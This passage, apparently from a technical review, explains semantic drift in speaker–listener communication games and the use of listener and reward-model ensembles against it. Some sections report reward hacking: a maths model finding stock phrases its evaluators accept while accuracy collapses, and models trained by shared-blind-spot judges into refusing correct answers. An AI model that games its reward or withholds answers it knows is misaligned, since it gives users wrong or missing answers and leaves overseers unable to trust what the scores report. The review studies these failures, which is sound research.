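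If the effects of several tokens simply added up, the best message would be the best token repeated ten times. The drifted speakers do often repeat words. Similarly, many of Nguyen and colleagues' images repeated one pattern many times, and when they removed some of the copies, the classifier's confidence often fell slightly.

The same thing happens whenever a program picks the highest-scoring option from many. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) examines systems in which a language model writes several answers and a reward model selects one. The more answers there are, the more likely it is that the selected one scored highest because of a scoring error. In one case, a long, methodical but incorrect solution scored higher than 99.8% of all answers.

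### Why another listener is left guessing

A held-out listener starts from different random numbers, so its random row for "invoice" is unrelated to the training listener's. The speaker chose "invoice" because it happened to have a lead of, say, 4.2 with the training listener. With the held-out listener, the lead is a new random value that is 0 on average and equally likely to favour any of the images. The held-out listener will therefore be right about a third of the time, however systematic the speaker's code is. This matches the 36% and 37% that Wang and colleagues found.

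The second listener's own random rows also produce unequal scores, and several tokens together may make it quite confident about the wrong image.

An input that misleads one network can also mislead another if both have learned from the input's parts. Nguyen and colleagues showed their evolved images to a second network, trained on the same data from a different random start. Some images got at least 99.99% confidence from both networks, while others fooled only the one they had evolved against. Both networks had learned from pixels of every kind, so they shared some weaknesses. Two listeners, however, share no learned response to a token that neither saw in training. The 15-token speaker's 80% success with held-out listeners also fits this explanation, because its messages used familiar words in ways the captions did not.

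### Testing the explanation

If untrained rows are the main cause, a listener that had learned every token should produce much less drift, as the colour game suggests. Some drift would remain, because Feng and colleagues got confident answers to nonsense made of ordinary words.

A later experiment was less encouraging, because training the listener on a vast range of words evidently did not prevent nonsense. Wirawarn, Wang and Goodman, in *Speaking with Confidence*, replaced the ShapeWorld listener with CLIP, a model that OpenAI had trained on 400 million pairs of images and text from the internet. CLIP was less confident about strange messages than a listener trained only on ShapeWorld. Yet for a yellow rectangle, the speakers that learned only from a listener's choices produced "siren dara dara dara" with one type of listener and "lewis prize prize lewis" with the other. Two messages are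 very little evidence, and some of CLIP's tokens may also be poorly trained.

Part of the reason may be that CLIP was also less confident about true captions. The speaker benefits from giving a true description only if it gets a higher reward than the best nonsense the speaker can find, and a listener that is less confident about all captions lowers both rewards. Wirawarn and colleagues conclude that a high reward for good descriptions is essential, and that a listener trained specifically on ShapeWorld provides it better than CLIP does.

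Another test would be to give all the listeners the same fixed table of word vectors and train only the rest of each network. If an untrained token's vector happened to lie near that of "red", all the listeners would then process the token somewhat like "red", and the drifted messages should work with held-out listeners more often than chance. That would make the drift harder to detect without making the messages any more meaningful to a person. If the shared table came from a model that already knew English, the effect could be useful, because "scarlet" would lie near "red" due to their similar meanings. Wang and colleagues report no such experiment, and the listeners in their ensemble share no encoders.

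The most direct test needs only the trained listeners that Wang and colleagues published. It replaces the rows of all tokens that never occur in captions with new random numbers. This wouldn't affect the listener's accuracy on true captions, but if the explanation is right, its accuracy on messages from its own drifted speaker should fall from 94% to about a third. Setting the same rows to zero and training a new speaker would show whether the drift depends on the rows being different. All the unfamiliar tokens would then be identical to the listener, so the speaker could use them only as filler between meaningful words.

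## Training a speaker against many listeners

A nonsense word that happens to lead one listener to the right image usually won't help a listener trained separately. To counter semantic drift, Wang and colleagues therefore rewarded the speaker based on the average answer of up to 30 listeners, so that a private code with any one of them would bring little reward.

### How averaging changes the reward

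The probability in the speaker's loss becomes

L(t | u) = (1/n) Σ L_j(t | u)

where n is the number of listeners and L_j(t | u) is the probability that listener j assigns to the target t after message u. The listeners start from different random numbers and learn from different parts of the data. They largely agree about "red circle", but not about "invoice".

Suppose that a nonsense message convinces one listener out of 30, which gives the target a probability of 0.98, while the other 29 give it one third each. The average is

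(0.98 + 29 × 0.333) / 30 = 0.355

and the loss is −ln 0.355, or 1.04. A true phrase that all 30 listeners accept at 0.92 has a loss of only 0.08. If the speaker had trained with the first listener alone, the nonsense would have had a loss of 0.02 and beaten the true phrase. Averaging therefore makes nonsense less rewarding without making good descriptions less rewarding too, which was the trouble with CLIP in the experiment by Wirawarn and colleagues.

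The other 29 listeners won't all be at exactly one third. A few will lean towards the target by chance, and the speaker can search for tokens that make many of them favour the target at once. We can roughly estimate how hard this is with the simple model from the previous section, in which every untrained token gives the target a random lead over the distractors. If the leads are independent between listeners, the standard deviation of the average lead over n listeners is √n times smaller than for a single listener.

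| Listeners | Average lead of the best of 51,000 untrained tokens | Average probability of the target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2 | 97% |
| 10 | 1.3 | 63% |
| 20 | 0.9 | 55% |
| 30 | 0.8 | 52% |

With 30 listeners, probably no untrained token has an average lead above 1. "Red" keeps its full lead with every listener, so it now stands out from the start of training instead of being one of hundreds of useful tokens.

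But the speaker can send ten tokens. If their effects added up, a message made of the ten best nonsense tokens would get about 95% from an ensemble of 30 listeners, although each token does very little on its own. This message would be harder for the speaker to find than "red", and it would fail with a thirty-first listener. Once the speaker had found it, however, the loss would not push the speaker away from it. The model is crude, since a GRU doesn't just add up its input, but it suggests that 30 listeners may discourage nonsense without ruling it out.

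### Calibration and accuracy

When Wang and colleagues measured entropy on messages without any domain tokens, the ensemble was much less certain than the single listener and closer to the ideal. The individual members need not be any less confident for this to happen. If three listeners each give 98% to a different image, their average is one third for every image, which is the highest possible entropy. In general,

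entropy of the average = average entropy of the members + disagreement

where the disagreement is never negative. In this example the members' average entropy is only 0.11 nats, and disagreement supplies the other 0.99.

This was a fairly easy test for the ensemble. The messages came from a speaker trained with a single listener, so training had not selected them for their effect on the other members. A harder test would be to search for nonsense messages that convince all 30 listeners at once and measure how confident the ensemble's average can become.

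Wang and colleagues then trained speakers with ensembles of 1, 10, 20 and 30 listeners, ten times for each size. With a single listener, accuracy on new games had fallen by 58 points when a held-out listener replaced the one used in training. This gap narrowed as the ensemble grew, and the speakers continued to do well on new games.

This is to be expected, because the held-out listener comes from the same training process as the ensemble. A model trained on many examples usually does better on a new one, and a speaker trained with many listeners should similarly do better with another of the same kind. The result is much weaker evidence about how the speaker would do with listeners of a different kind, such as people.

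### Why dropout did not help

Training 30 listeners takes 30 times as much compute as training one. Dropout produces varied answers with less compute. It switches off a random part of a network each time the network runs, so running one listener n times gives n slightly different answers, which can be averaged in the same way.

Training speakers against a listener with dropout didn't work. The listener's predictions on nonsense were nearly as confident as an ordinary listener's, and more runs did not close the gap between training and held-out listeners. The dropout rate was 0.1. Rates of 0.2 and 0.3 made no difference to the entropy, and the speakers' accuracy stayed within the margin of error. Wang and colleagues call the result somewhat surprising and don't explain it.

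The likely reason is that all the runs use the same table of word vectors. Wang and colleagues applied dropout between the two layers of the listener's GRU and inside its image encoder, but not to the table. The random row for "invoice" is therefore identical in every run, and if it resembles the row for "red" in one run, it does so in all of them. Separately trained listeners have different random rows. The later stages don't differ much between runs either. The first layer of the GRU passes on 100 numbers at each step, and any two runs keep about 81 of the same numbers at a dropout rate of 0.1, or about 49 at 0.3.

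If this explanation is right, dropout on the rows wouldn't help much, because the remaining numbers would still be the same in every run. Giving each run new random rows for all untrained tokens would work better, imitating the disagreement of an ensemble while training only one listener. Wang and colleagues did not try this.

### How much drift remains

With 30 listeners, token overlap rose from 1.0% to 48.4%, a very large improvement for a speaker that has never seen a caption and could use 51,000 tokens. But slightly more than half of its tokens still came from outside the domain. The messages therefore support a weaker claim than Wang and colleagues' conclusion that speakers trained with an ensemble "avoid semantic drift".

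Results also varied widely between runs. If the average's margin of 12.3 points is a standard error over ten runs, like the margins for the earlier speakers, the runs had a standard deviation of about 39 points. That is close to the maximum for a percentage, so some speakers probably used mostly shape and colour words while others used hardly any. An ensemble of 30 would then work well in some runs and badly in others. Elsewhere Wang and colleagues give 51.6% as the overlap of messages from a speaker of this type. This and the 48.4% average add up to exactly 100, so one of them may be the share of tokens outside the domain, but both are about half.

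The word-vector distances from the true captions, where lower is better, are mixed.

| Speaker | All words added together | First word only |
|---|---|---|
| 15 tokens | 9.2 ± 3.74 | 6.43 ± 2.54 |
| 51,000 tokens, 30 listeners | 10.37 ± 2.41 | 8.52 ± 0.50 |
| 51,000 tokens, one listener | 13.03 ± 3.62 | 8.72 ± 0.44 |

Training against the ensemble closes about 70% of the gap between the single-listener speaker and the small-vocabulary speaker when all the words in a message are added up. For the first word it closes only 9%, and the improvement of 0.20 is smaller than the spread of either figure. If half the speaker's words are names of shapes and colours, such a small improvement on the first word is odd, unless those names mostly come later in the message.

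The ensemble-trained speaker also repeats itself, which is still drift by Wang and colleagues' definition. A person might well understand "red red circle circle" but be puzzled by a message that mixes "red" with fragments of unrelated words. The experiment didn't test this, because no people took part. It showed that the messages work with other networks trained on the same kind of captions, and that they contain far more recognisable words than before.

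### Ensembles of reward models

A chatbot can exploit errors in the reward model used to train it, much as a speaker exploits a listener's errors. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested ensembles as a way to reduce this problem. They used a large reward model in place of human judgement and trained five small ones to imitate it. In some runs, they deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the preferences in the training data. They combined the five models' scores by taking the mean, taking the lowest, or subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean.

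Ensembles improved on the average single reward model by up to about 30% with clean data and 75% with noisy data when their scores were used to pick the best of 12,500 answers. With noisy data, though, the plain mean eventually selected worse answers as the search went on, while the two more cautious rules did not. In reinforcement learning, even the cautious rules needed a small penalty for departing from the original language model, a twentieth of the penalty needed with a single reward model. Most of the benefit came from the first four or five members.

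Taking the plain mean is less of a problem with listeners than with reward models. One reward model that greatly overrates an answer can pull up the whole average, because its score has no upper limit. A listener's probability can't exceed 1, so a single listener among 30 can add at most 0.033 to the mean.

Using the lowest score as the reward would work poorly with Wang and colleagues' listeners. If each of 30 listeners got 8% of true captions wrong, independently of the others, at least one would be wrong in 92% of games. The speaker would get a low reward for most true descriptions. Subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean would be less severe, but Wang and colleagues tested only the mean.

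Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, examined where the differences between ensemble members come from. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, then fine-tuned each into five reward models per task, using different seeds. The 25 reward models for each task were almost equally accurate on ordinary data. But when answers were selected because one of these models scored them highly, models from other pretraining runs gave them much lower scores than models from the same run did. Ensembles of models from different pretraining runs therefore worked better. In one summarisation test, answers chosen by such an ensemble beat the original model's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble from a single pretraining run and 85.3% for the average single reward model.

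Wang and colleagues' listeners were not pretrained, so they differed in everything, including their random responses to unknown words. This makes the shapes game unusually favourable to ensembles. Listeners that need to understand ordinary English will probably all start from one pretrained model, with the same word vectors. A token that this model had hardly learned could then mislead every listener in the same way, and adding more listeners would do little to catch messages that use it.

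### Errors that all members share

Even the more varied ensembles failed when all members had the same error. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, training on the ensemble's score raised the share of answers formatted as lists to roughly 50%, compared with about 8% in the human preference data. Summaries became twice as long in one task, while in another, which rewarded factual accuracy, they became short and left out numbers. Every reward model in the ensemble gave higher scores to outputs with these changes, so averaging the scores did not prevent them.

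More recent theory describes the limit precisely. In Afrin and Shihab (2026), *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, the variance of the average error of J judges is

σ² × ( 1/J + ρ × (J − 1)/J )

where σ² is the variance of one judge's error and ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. As J grows, the first part disappears and the second approaches ρσ². If ρ is 0.4, even an infinite number of judges would leave 40% of the variance. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove a related result for training. As an ensemble grows, a model trained on its mean score approaches the model that one would get from the average of all such reward models, and the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If that average is biased, a larger ensemble just brings the trained model closer to the bias.

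Correlations between language models are high. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven companies, including the since-superseded GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391. The effective number of independent votes is

n / ( 1 + (n − 1) × correlation )

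which comes to about 2.2 for the nine judges and can never exceed 2.6 at this correlation, however many more one adds. Thirty such judges would be worth 2.4. The majority was right 72.0% of the time, barely more than the best single judge at 71.8%, whereas independent judges with the same individual records would have reached about 94%. Better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to agree when both were wrong.

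Disagreement between judges still helps against errors that only one of them makes. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer medical questions, with two language models as judges. The model scored 0.307 on a medical benchmark when trained with the plain mean of the judges' scores, and 0.339 with the best single judge. Excluding the roughly 5% of answers on which the judges disagreed most raised the score to 0.347. Afrin and Shihab found that using the plain mean of five judges' scores instead of a single judge to select answers to maths problems raised the share of correct selections by 2.8 percentage points, and none of the more elaborate rules clearly improved on the mean.

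Disagreement among judges cannot reveal an error that they all share. Afrin and Shihab prove this by substitution. If every judge overrates an answer by the same amount, the scores are identical to those of a better answer rated correctly. Telling the two apart requires information from outside the ensemble.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) ran an experiment that closely resembles communication-based training. A language model learned to solve school maths problems, and its reward depended on how confidently an evaluator answered yes when asked whether the solution was correct. Accuracy rose, then collapsed while the reward continued to climb. Averaging four different evaluators made the reward smoother but did not prevent the collapse, because the model found stock phrases that most of the evaluators accepted. Showing the evaluator the right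 answer in 1% of the training problems largely prevented the collapse. The closest equivalent in a referential game would be to have a person occasionally play the listener.

An error that judges share can also train a model to withhold correct answers. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained two models to answer factual questions or say that they didn't know. Their judges were strict, and judges from four companies tended to reject the same correct answers, particularly about the capitals of former states such as Yugoslavia. A majority vote of five judges was no better. After training, the models refused to name 85% and 95% of the former capitals they had known. They had been right about twelve such capitals during training, and the vote had rejected ten or eleven of those answers.

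A speaker could likewise stop using a perfectly good word, such as "scarlet", because none of its listeners had learned it.

The repetition in the ensemble-trained speaker's messages may be a shared error of the opposite kind. True captions don't contain "red red red", so no listener has learned to interpret it. But every listener has learned to favour red images when a message contains "red", and may well favour them more strongly when the word appears three times. If so, every listener rewards repetition, and adding more listeners will not discourage it. Held-out listeners won't reveal the problem either, because they would respond the same way. Wang and colleagues could check this with their existing listeners by comparing the listeners' confidence in a red image when the message is "red" and when it is "red red red".

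### Populations in other communication games

Researchers have used groups of listeners in other ways, with less consistent results. *To Populate is To Regulate* (2019) draws one speaker and one listener at a time from a population, and each pair plays a series of games before the next takes over. Players learn from their current partner, so a speaker never gets the averaged reward that Wang and colleagues used.

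Wang and colleagues cite *Ease-of-Teaching and Language Structure from Emergent Communication* (2019) in support of using populations, but its results on population size suggest the opposite. Speakers in that experiment invented a language together with 1, 2 or 10 listeners, which the program replaced with untrained ones from time to time. New listeners learned the language most easily when the speaker had had one listener, less easily when it had had 2, and least easily when it had had 10. Replacing listeners seemed to help, but having more of them at once did not. However, these listeners started with no language, so they had nothing in common for the speaker to discover, whereas Wang and colleagues trained their listeners on captions, which gave them a shared understanding of words like "red".

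The effect of a population can also come partly from how much practice each agent gets. *On the role of population heterogeneity in emergent communication* (2022) varied the number of speakers and listeners from 1 to 100 and found that the ratio between them strongly affected the resulting language. When listeners outnumber speakers, each speaker plays more games and learns faster than each listener. Wang and colleagues' listeners had stopped learning before the speaker began, so this doesn't apply to them.

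Averaging over listeners also helps little when they have good reasons to disagree. *Few-shot Language Coordination by Modeling Theory of Mind* (2021) describes a multilingual game with ten images and a varied population of listeners, some of them held out for testing. An ordinary speaker succeeded with the test listeners 37% of the time, compared with 91% for a gold-standard speaker. A speaker that built a model of its current listener over a session of 20 games did significantly better than the ordinary one. People also differ in the words they know, so a speaker trained to suit the average listener may need to adapt to the one it is talking to.

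Populations can also help train listeners. *Dynamic population-based meta-learning for multi-agent communication with natural language* (2021) trains a listener with a growing population of speakers, then tests it with human speakers. Wang and colleagues did not test their speakers with human listeners.

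## How a speaker that knows English drifts: the translation game

The speakers in the shapes game had never learned English. Lee and colleagues tested whether a speaker that starts out knowing English, and so has words that already work, would keep using it. They used two translation systems: the speaker turned French into English, and the listener turned that English into German. Training rewarded only the German, which improved while the English deteriorated badly.

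The translation game isn't quite a referential game, because the listener writes a sentence instead of picking an image. This change makes drift much easier to measure, because every French sentence comes with a human English translation to compare the speaker's message with.

### The game and its scores

Both systems first learned to translate from transcripts of TED talks. They then played the game with Multi30k, a set of 30,000 photographs, each captioned in French, English and German. The captions are very different from the talks, so neither system translated them well at first. The speaker could choose from about 20,000 tokens, but the human English captions in the development set, which the researchers used to monitor training, contain only 3,046 distinct tokens.

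In each round the speaker reads a French caption and writes an English message m. Its reward is

R = log p_B( German caption | m )

where p_B is the probability that the listener gives to the human German caption after reading the message. The speaker learns by REINFORCE, with a bonus for randomness. The listener also goes on learning, from the speaker's messages and the German captions, so it is a joint listener. The human English captions play no part in the training.

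Lee and colleagues scored both translations with BLEU, which Papineni, Roukos and colleagues defined in *BLEU* (2002). It measures how many of a translation's words, and of its sequences of two, three and four words, also occur in a human translation, with a penalty for translations that are too short. A repeated word counts only as often as it occurs in the human translation, so if that is "The cat is on the mat", then "the the the the the the the" gets credit for only two of its seven words. The scores here run from 0 to 100 but are not percentages of correct sentences. In Papineni and colleagues' test, a human translator scored only 25.7 against two reference translations. BLEU is meant for whole test sets, because a good translation of a single sentence can score badly just by using different words.

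Lee and colleagues had to limit each message to the length of the French sentence. The reward gave the speaker no incentive to stop, and it tended to send the same token over and over. This repetition lowers BLEU because the extra words match nothing in the reference translation, and it would have hidden any other change in the language. The listener needed no limit because it learned where to stop from the German captions.

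### What the reward does to the English

| Training after the TED talks | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Listener only | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both, reward for the German alone | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Both, with image grounding | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| Both, with a Wikipedia language model | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| Both, with a caption language model | 25.05 | 27.66 |
| Both, with the Wikipedia model and grounding | 23.65 | 27.87 |
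| Both, with the caption model and grounding | 26.24 | 27.86 |

With reward for the German alone, the German score rose by 8.2 points and the English score fell by 14.8. Little of the gain in German depended on changing the English. When Lee and colleagues froze the speaker and trained only the listener (second row), the German score still rose by 6.1 points, presumably because the listener got used to captions. Letting the speaker change too added another 2.1 points, not much more than the standard deviation of 1.5 across the three runs.

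The GitHub user JACKHAHA363 reproduced this drift from an earlier version of the paper in *Submission for #97* (2019), and found that the results depended on adjusting the reward for length, which the paper had not mentioned. The reproduction did not cover grounding.

*Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) repeated the game with Gumbel-softmax in place of REINFORCE. The English score fell from 29.39 to 14.5 without a limit on length and to 23.41 with one, while the German score reached about 27 in both cases. The limit clearly matters, but it doesn't explain why Lee and colleagues' speaker, which had the same limit, fell further, to 12.38. The noisier signal from REINFORCE and the bonus for randomness may have pushed that speaker further from ordinary English.

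Lu and colleagues also gave the English messages to a separately trained image ranker, which tried to pick the right photograph from 20. This is a referential game with a held-out listener, where guessing succeeds 5% of the time. The ranker picked correctly 21.9% of the time with the original system's English, but only 9.7% after training without the length limit. With the limit it scored 18.9%, so most of the content it could use had survived. The messages were still very odd English, and a language model assigned them almost as low a probability as the messages from the speaker trained without the limit.

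### Repeated words and lost grammar

For the caption "an old man wearing a black jacket is looking on the table", Lee and colleagues' speaker sent "a old teaching black watching on the table table table table table table". The message shows structural drift, and "teaching" looks like semantic drift too.

Word counts over the whole development set show the same tendencies. The speaker used 3,197 different tokens after training, up from 2,867 before and more than in the human captions. But each message contained fewer different tokens, an average of 9.2 instead of 12.0. The figures imply that the length of a typical message stayed at about 14 tokens, while repeats rose from about two to five.

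The speaker used common tokens less often and rare ones more often, so its word frequencies were flatter than in normal English. Lee and colleagues suggest that common words are less useful for telling one meaning from another. The listener can also supply many of them itself. It learned from its German training that a noun usually needs an article and a sentence needs a full stop, so the speaker loses little reward by leaving these out. Repeating "table" carries no penalty within the length limit and might make the listener less likely to miss the word.

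The increase in different tokens is small compared with what happened in the shapes game, where 99% of the large-vocabulary speaker's tokens came from outside the domain. A speaker that starts with English seems mostly to misuse and rearrange words it already used. The counts don't prove this, because they don't show how many of the 3,197 tokens also occur in the human captions.

Lu and colleagues' speaker drifted further with rare words, joining subword tokens into strings such as "cfighting" and "acacgame", which resemble the run-together messages in the shapes game.

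It is hard to tell from one sentence whether a strange message is a code. The German translation of the "old teaching" message correctly mentions an old man. "Teaching" may have come to mean "man", or the listener may have guessed, since many captions are about men. The listener also gave the man a black shirt instead of a jacket, so some information had been lost.

### How "punk" came to mean "child"

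The evidence for a code is much stronger in one case, where one of Lee and colleagues' speakers used "punk" for "child". The speaker used "punk" in 15 of the 35 development set examples that have "child" in the human English caption.

One caption describes a child sitting on a rock formation. The speaker sent "a punk sitting sitting on on a broken", and the listener produced "ein kind sitzt auf einem felsen" ("a child sits on a rock"), which matches the human German caption exactly. The English message scores poorly on BLEU because only four of its eight words and two of its seven word pairs count as matches, and no three-word sequence does. Replacing "punk" with "toddler" would not have changed the score. BLEU can show that the wording has moved away from the human caption, but someone has to read the messages to tell whether a new word is a synonym or a private code.

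No example in the training data linked "punk" to children, so the two systems must have given it this meaning during the game. Lee and colleagues don't say whether "punk" also occurs in the captions in its ordinary sense. Either way, like the out-of-domain tokens in the shapes game, "punk" had little or no use in the task and came to express one of the task's most common meanings.

The drift must have come about differently, though. In the shapes game, the speaker had no word for "red" and found tokens that happened to influence a listener that could not change. In the translation game, the speaker had presumably learned the word "child" from the TED talks, and the listener could learn new meanings.

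This probably happened because an accidental word choice reinforced itself, though Lee and colleagues did not test this explanation. Suppose the speaker happens to write "punk" in a message about a child on a swing. The listener may still give "kind" a fairly high probability because of the rest of the message. The reward is then good, so REINFORCE raises the probability of every word in the message, including "punk". Meanwhile the listener learns from this example that "punk" goes with "kind", so the next such message will earn a higher reward. A rare word suits this process because few other sentences teach the listener its old meaning. If the speaker wrote "dog" for "child", the many captions about dogs would keep correcting the listener.

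If drift starts with accidents, different training runs should drift in different ways. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, found some evidence of this in language models that write out their reasoning. They trained three small models on school maths problems, five times each from different random seeds, and rewarded them only for the final answer. They gave part of one run's reasoning, without the question, to the other runs of the same model and had them guess that run's answer. For the Llama and Gemma models, the rewarded runs guessed one another's answers less accurately than runs trained to imitate written solutions did. For Qwen, which could already solve most of the problems, the result was the opposite.

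The comparison favours imitation because runs that copy the same solutions will resemble one another. It therefore doesn't show how far the rewarded runs had moved apart since the start of training. But in a separate test, three outside models also had more trouble following the rewarded Llama and Gemma runs.

### Why a reward for fluency is not enough

Lee and colleagues tried two ways to keep the speaker's English intact. The first rewards fluency:

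R = log p_B( German caption | m ) + β_LM log p_LM( m )

Here p_LM(m) is the probability that a language model trained on ordinary English gives to the message, and β_LM sets how much this counts. The second, visual grounding, rewards messages that fit the photograph:

R = log p_B( German caption | m ) + β_G log p_G( photograph | m )

The last term comes from a network that had learned to match photographs with human captions. It works like a second listener in a referential game and processes the message as it would a normal caption. When the researchers used both remedies, they added both terms to the original reward.

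The fluency reward raised the English score from 12.38 to 21.63 with a language model trained on Wikipedia articles, and to 25.05 with one trained on MS COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. But the improvement was mostly in the grammar. Using TED talks, the researchers also checked, for each type of word, how often the speaker used the words that appeared in the human translation.

| Reward | "to" | Full stops | Determiners | Nouns | Verbs | Adjectives |
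|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German alone | 22% | 36% | 57% | 38% | 17% | 32% |
| With fluency | 55% | 84% | 72% | 39% | 18% | 21% |
| With fluency and grounding | 62% | 88% | 74% | 43% | 26% | 33% |

The fluency reward more than doubled the figures for "to" and full stops, but hardly changed those for nouns and verbs, and lowered the figure for adjectives. Lee and colleagues give no figures for the original system, so the table doesn't show how much each type had deteriorated during training. Exact matching also misses synonyms. Still, the contrast between the first two rows is large.

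The formula partly explains this. A language model gives common words a higher probability than rare ones, so the speaker can raise its reward by choosing a common word whether or not it fits. Suppose a vague word has a probability of 1 in 20 and the correct word 1 in 10,000. The fluency term is 6.2 × β_LM higher for the vague word. Unless the correct word raises the reward for the German translation by at least that much, the speaker gets more reward from the vague one. The speaker with the fluency reward used only 2,438 different tokens on the captions, fewer than the original system.

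It also added unnecessary quotation marks. For example, it ended the message about the old man with a full stop and two closing quotation marks. Quotation marks are common in language-model training texts but rare in captions. They were the 17th most frequent token in the human English and the second most frequent in this speaker's messages.

More fundamentally, the language model scores a message without the French sentence or the photograph, so its score can't measure whether the message is true. "A punk is sitting on a rock" is good English whether or not the photograph shows a punk. Lee and colleagues found a few such word swaps among speakers with the fluency reward, though fewer than without it. During training, the speaker with only the fluency reward produced slightly more probable English than the one with both rewards, but its messages were further from the human translations.

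Giving the fluency reward word by word instead of once per message made the results worse. Lee and colleagues suspect that training then optimized the speaker for this more frequent reward at the expense of the German translation.

### What grounding adds

Grounding alone did little to preserve the English, which scored 14.20. This makes sense if the photograph-matching network behaves like the listeners in the shapes game. It can recognise a picture from "football red coach" without grammar, and it may respond strongly to strings that no person would write.

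Adding grounding to the fluency reward raised the English score by another 1.1 to 2.0 points, depending on the language model. The speaker's messages contained more of the right nouns, verbs and adjectives, and the researchers saw no swaps like "punk". The best combination reached 26.24, less than a point below the original system. For the old man, it produced "an old man in a black jacket looking on the table".

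The size of the effect is less certain than the paper suggests. With both rewards, scores had a standard deviation of up to 1.9 points across runs. Lee and colleagues report a statistically significant improvement with each of four language models, but they compared sentences from only one run with grounding and one without. This is stronger evidence that those two runs differ than that another pair would.

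The choice of text for the language model made a larger difference than grounding did. The caption model without grounding scored 25.05 BLEU, while the Wikipedia model with grounding scored 23.65. Some of this gap may reflect style, since BLEU compares the messages with captions, and a language model trained on captions pushes the speaker to write in their style. Grounding had a similar advantage because the matching network was trained on Flickr30k, the collection from which Multi30k takes its photographs and English captions. The speaker never saw the human English captions, but the network that rewarded it had probably been trained on many of them. Less of this help would be available in a task without such captions.

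### Whether keeping English costs anything

The German score rose from 24.51 with the original reward to about 28 with both remedies, even though a speaker that must stay close to English has fewer messages to choose from. The speaker with the original reward could have sent the same messages, so it must have failed to find them. Lee and colleagues suggest that the extra rewards confine the search to a smaller and more stable set of messages. These rewards also give the speaker more information about each message, and a speaker that keeps to English lets the listener use what it learned from the TED talks.

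The benefit to the German may depend partly on the training method. In Lu and colleagues' version, the German scored 27.11 when the speaker was trained with Gumbel-softmax and no extra reward, and 22.02 when the speaker was frozen, so changing the English added about five points. But their proposed remedy kept the English at its original level and brought the German to 28.29.

A theorem by Sullivan and Koller seems to point the other way. They consider a model that writes out its reasoning z before giving an answer y to a question x. If only the answer earns a reward, the expected reward depends on

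π(y | x) = Σ π(y | x, z) × π(z | x)

where the sum runs over all possible reasoning. The model can shift probability from readable to unreadable reasoning without changing the total, as long as the answers stay the same. Sullivan and Koller prove that drift therefore has no upper limit, whatever model one starts from. The translation game allows much the same thing. If the speaker exchanges "punk" and "child" everywhere and the listener exchanges them back, the German is identical. Starting with English doesn't rule this out.

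Sullivan and Koller also prove that for any limit on drift, some looser limit allows a higher maximum reward. But this result concerns the best possible model under each limit, whereas the translation experiments show the models that training produced. Their measure of drift also includes the answers. A model that becomes nearly certain of the right answer gives almost no probability to the other answers people might offer, and this counts as drift even if its reasoning stays in perfect English. They say that the reward lost by limiting drift probably depends on the task, and they have not yet measured it.

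## When speaker and listener learn together

"Punk" could come to mean "child" in the translation game because the listener was learning too. After every game, training makes a joint listener more likely to choose the target when it next receives the same message. Suppose a speaker says "square" for a red circle. A fixed listener will keep picking squares, so training discourages the speaker from using the word this way. A joint listener learns from the same game that "square" can mean a circle, and then both players win. Training doesn't treat this change in meaning as an error, because the target counts as the right answer whatever the message was. Researchers call this mutual adjustment co-adaptation.

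Rita, Pietquin and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Communication*, derived what the best possible listener would do with a given speaker. If p(x) is how often object x is the target, and π(m | x) is the probability that the speaker describes it with message m, the best listener gives x the probability

ρ*(x | m) = p(x) π(m | x) / Σ p(x′) π(m | x′)

where the sum runs over all objects. Say that red circles and blue squares are equally common, and that the speaker says "red" for 90% of the circles and 10% of the squares. After "red", the best listener gives the circle a probability of 90%. If the speaker reverses its habit, the best listener reverses too. The formula contains the speaker's present usage and nothing about English.

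### An information part and a co-adaptation part

Rita and colleagues used this listener to split the loss in two:

loss = H(X | M) + average over m of D( ρ*(· | m) ‖ ρ(· | m) )

The information part, H(X | M), is the uncertainty about the object that remains given the message and the speaker's habits. It is zero when each message is used for only one object. In the co-adaptation part, ρ is the actual listener and D is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. This part is zero when the listener interprets every message as well as possible. The split comes from writing log ρ as log ρ* + log(ρ/ρ*) and averaging the two terms separately. The main proof covers games where the listener must reconstruct the object, and an appendix extends it to games with distractors.

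If a speaker always says "red" for the circle and "blue" for the square, the information part of the loss is zero. A listener that assigns 80% probability to the right object then has a loss of −ln 0.8, or 0.22, all of it from co-adaptation. When the speaker swaps the two words, the information part stays at zero, but the co-adaptation part rises to −ln 0.2, or 1.61. Training can lower it again by changing either player. If the listener changes, "red" comes to mean what "blue" used to mean, and neither player is penalized.

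When the listener is fixed, only the speaker can reduce the co-adaptation part. It can use words the way the listener learned them, or it can adapt its word use to the listener's accidental responses, as the large-vocabulary speaker did in the shapes game.

Rita and colleagues instead asked why invented codes often fail with new objects. Their objects had six attributes with ten possible values each, giving a million combinations, and the players trained on 4,000 of them. Messages had up to ten tokens from a vocabulary of ten. To measure the two parts of the loss, the researchers froze both players and trained a fresh listener on the speaker's messages until it stopped improving. The fresh listener's loss estimates the information part, and the original listener's additional loss is the co-adaptation part.

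The information part soon fell to about zero, even for new objects. The co-adaptation part kept falling on the training objects but grew on new ones. So the speaker's messages distinguished objects it had never seen, but the listener had overfitted and couldn't interpret the messages about them.

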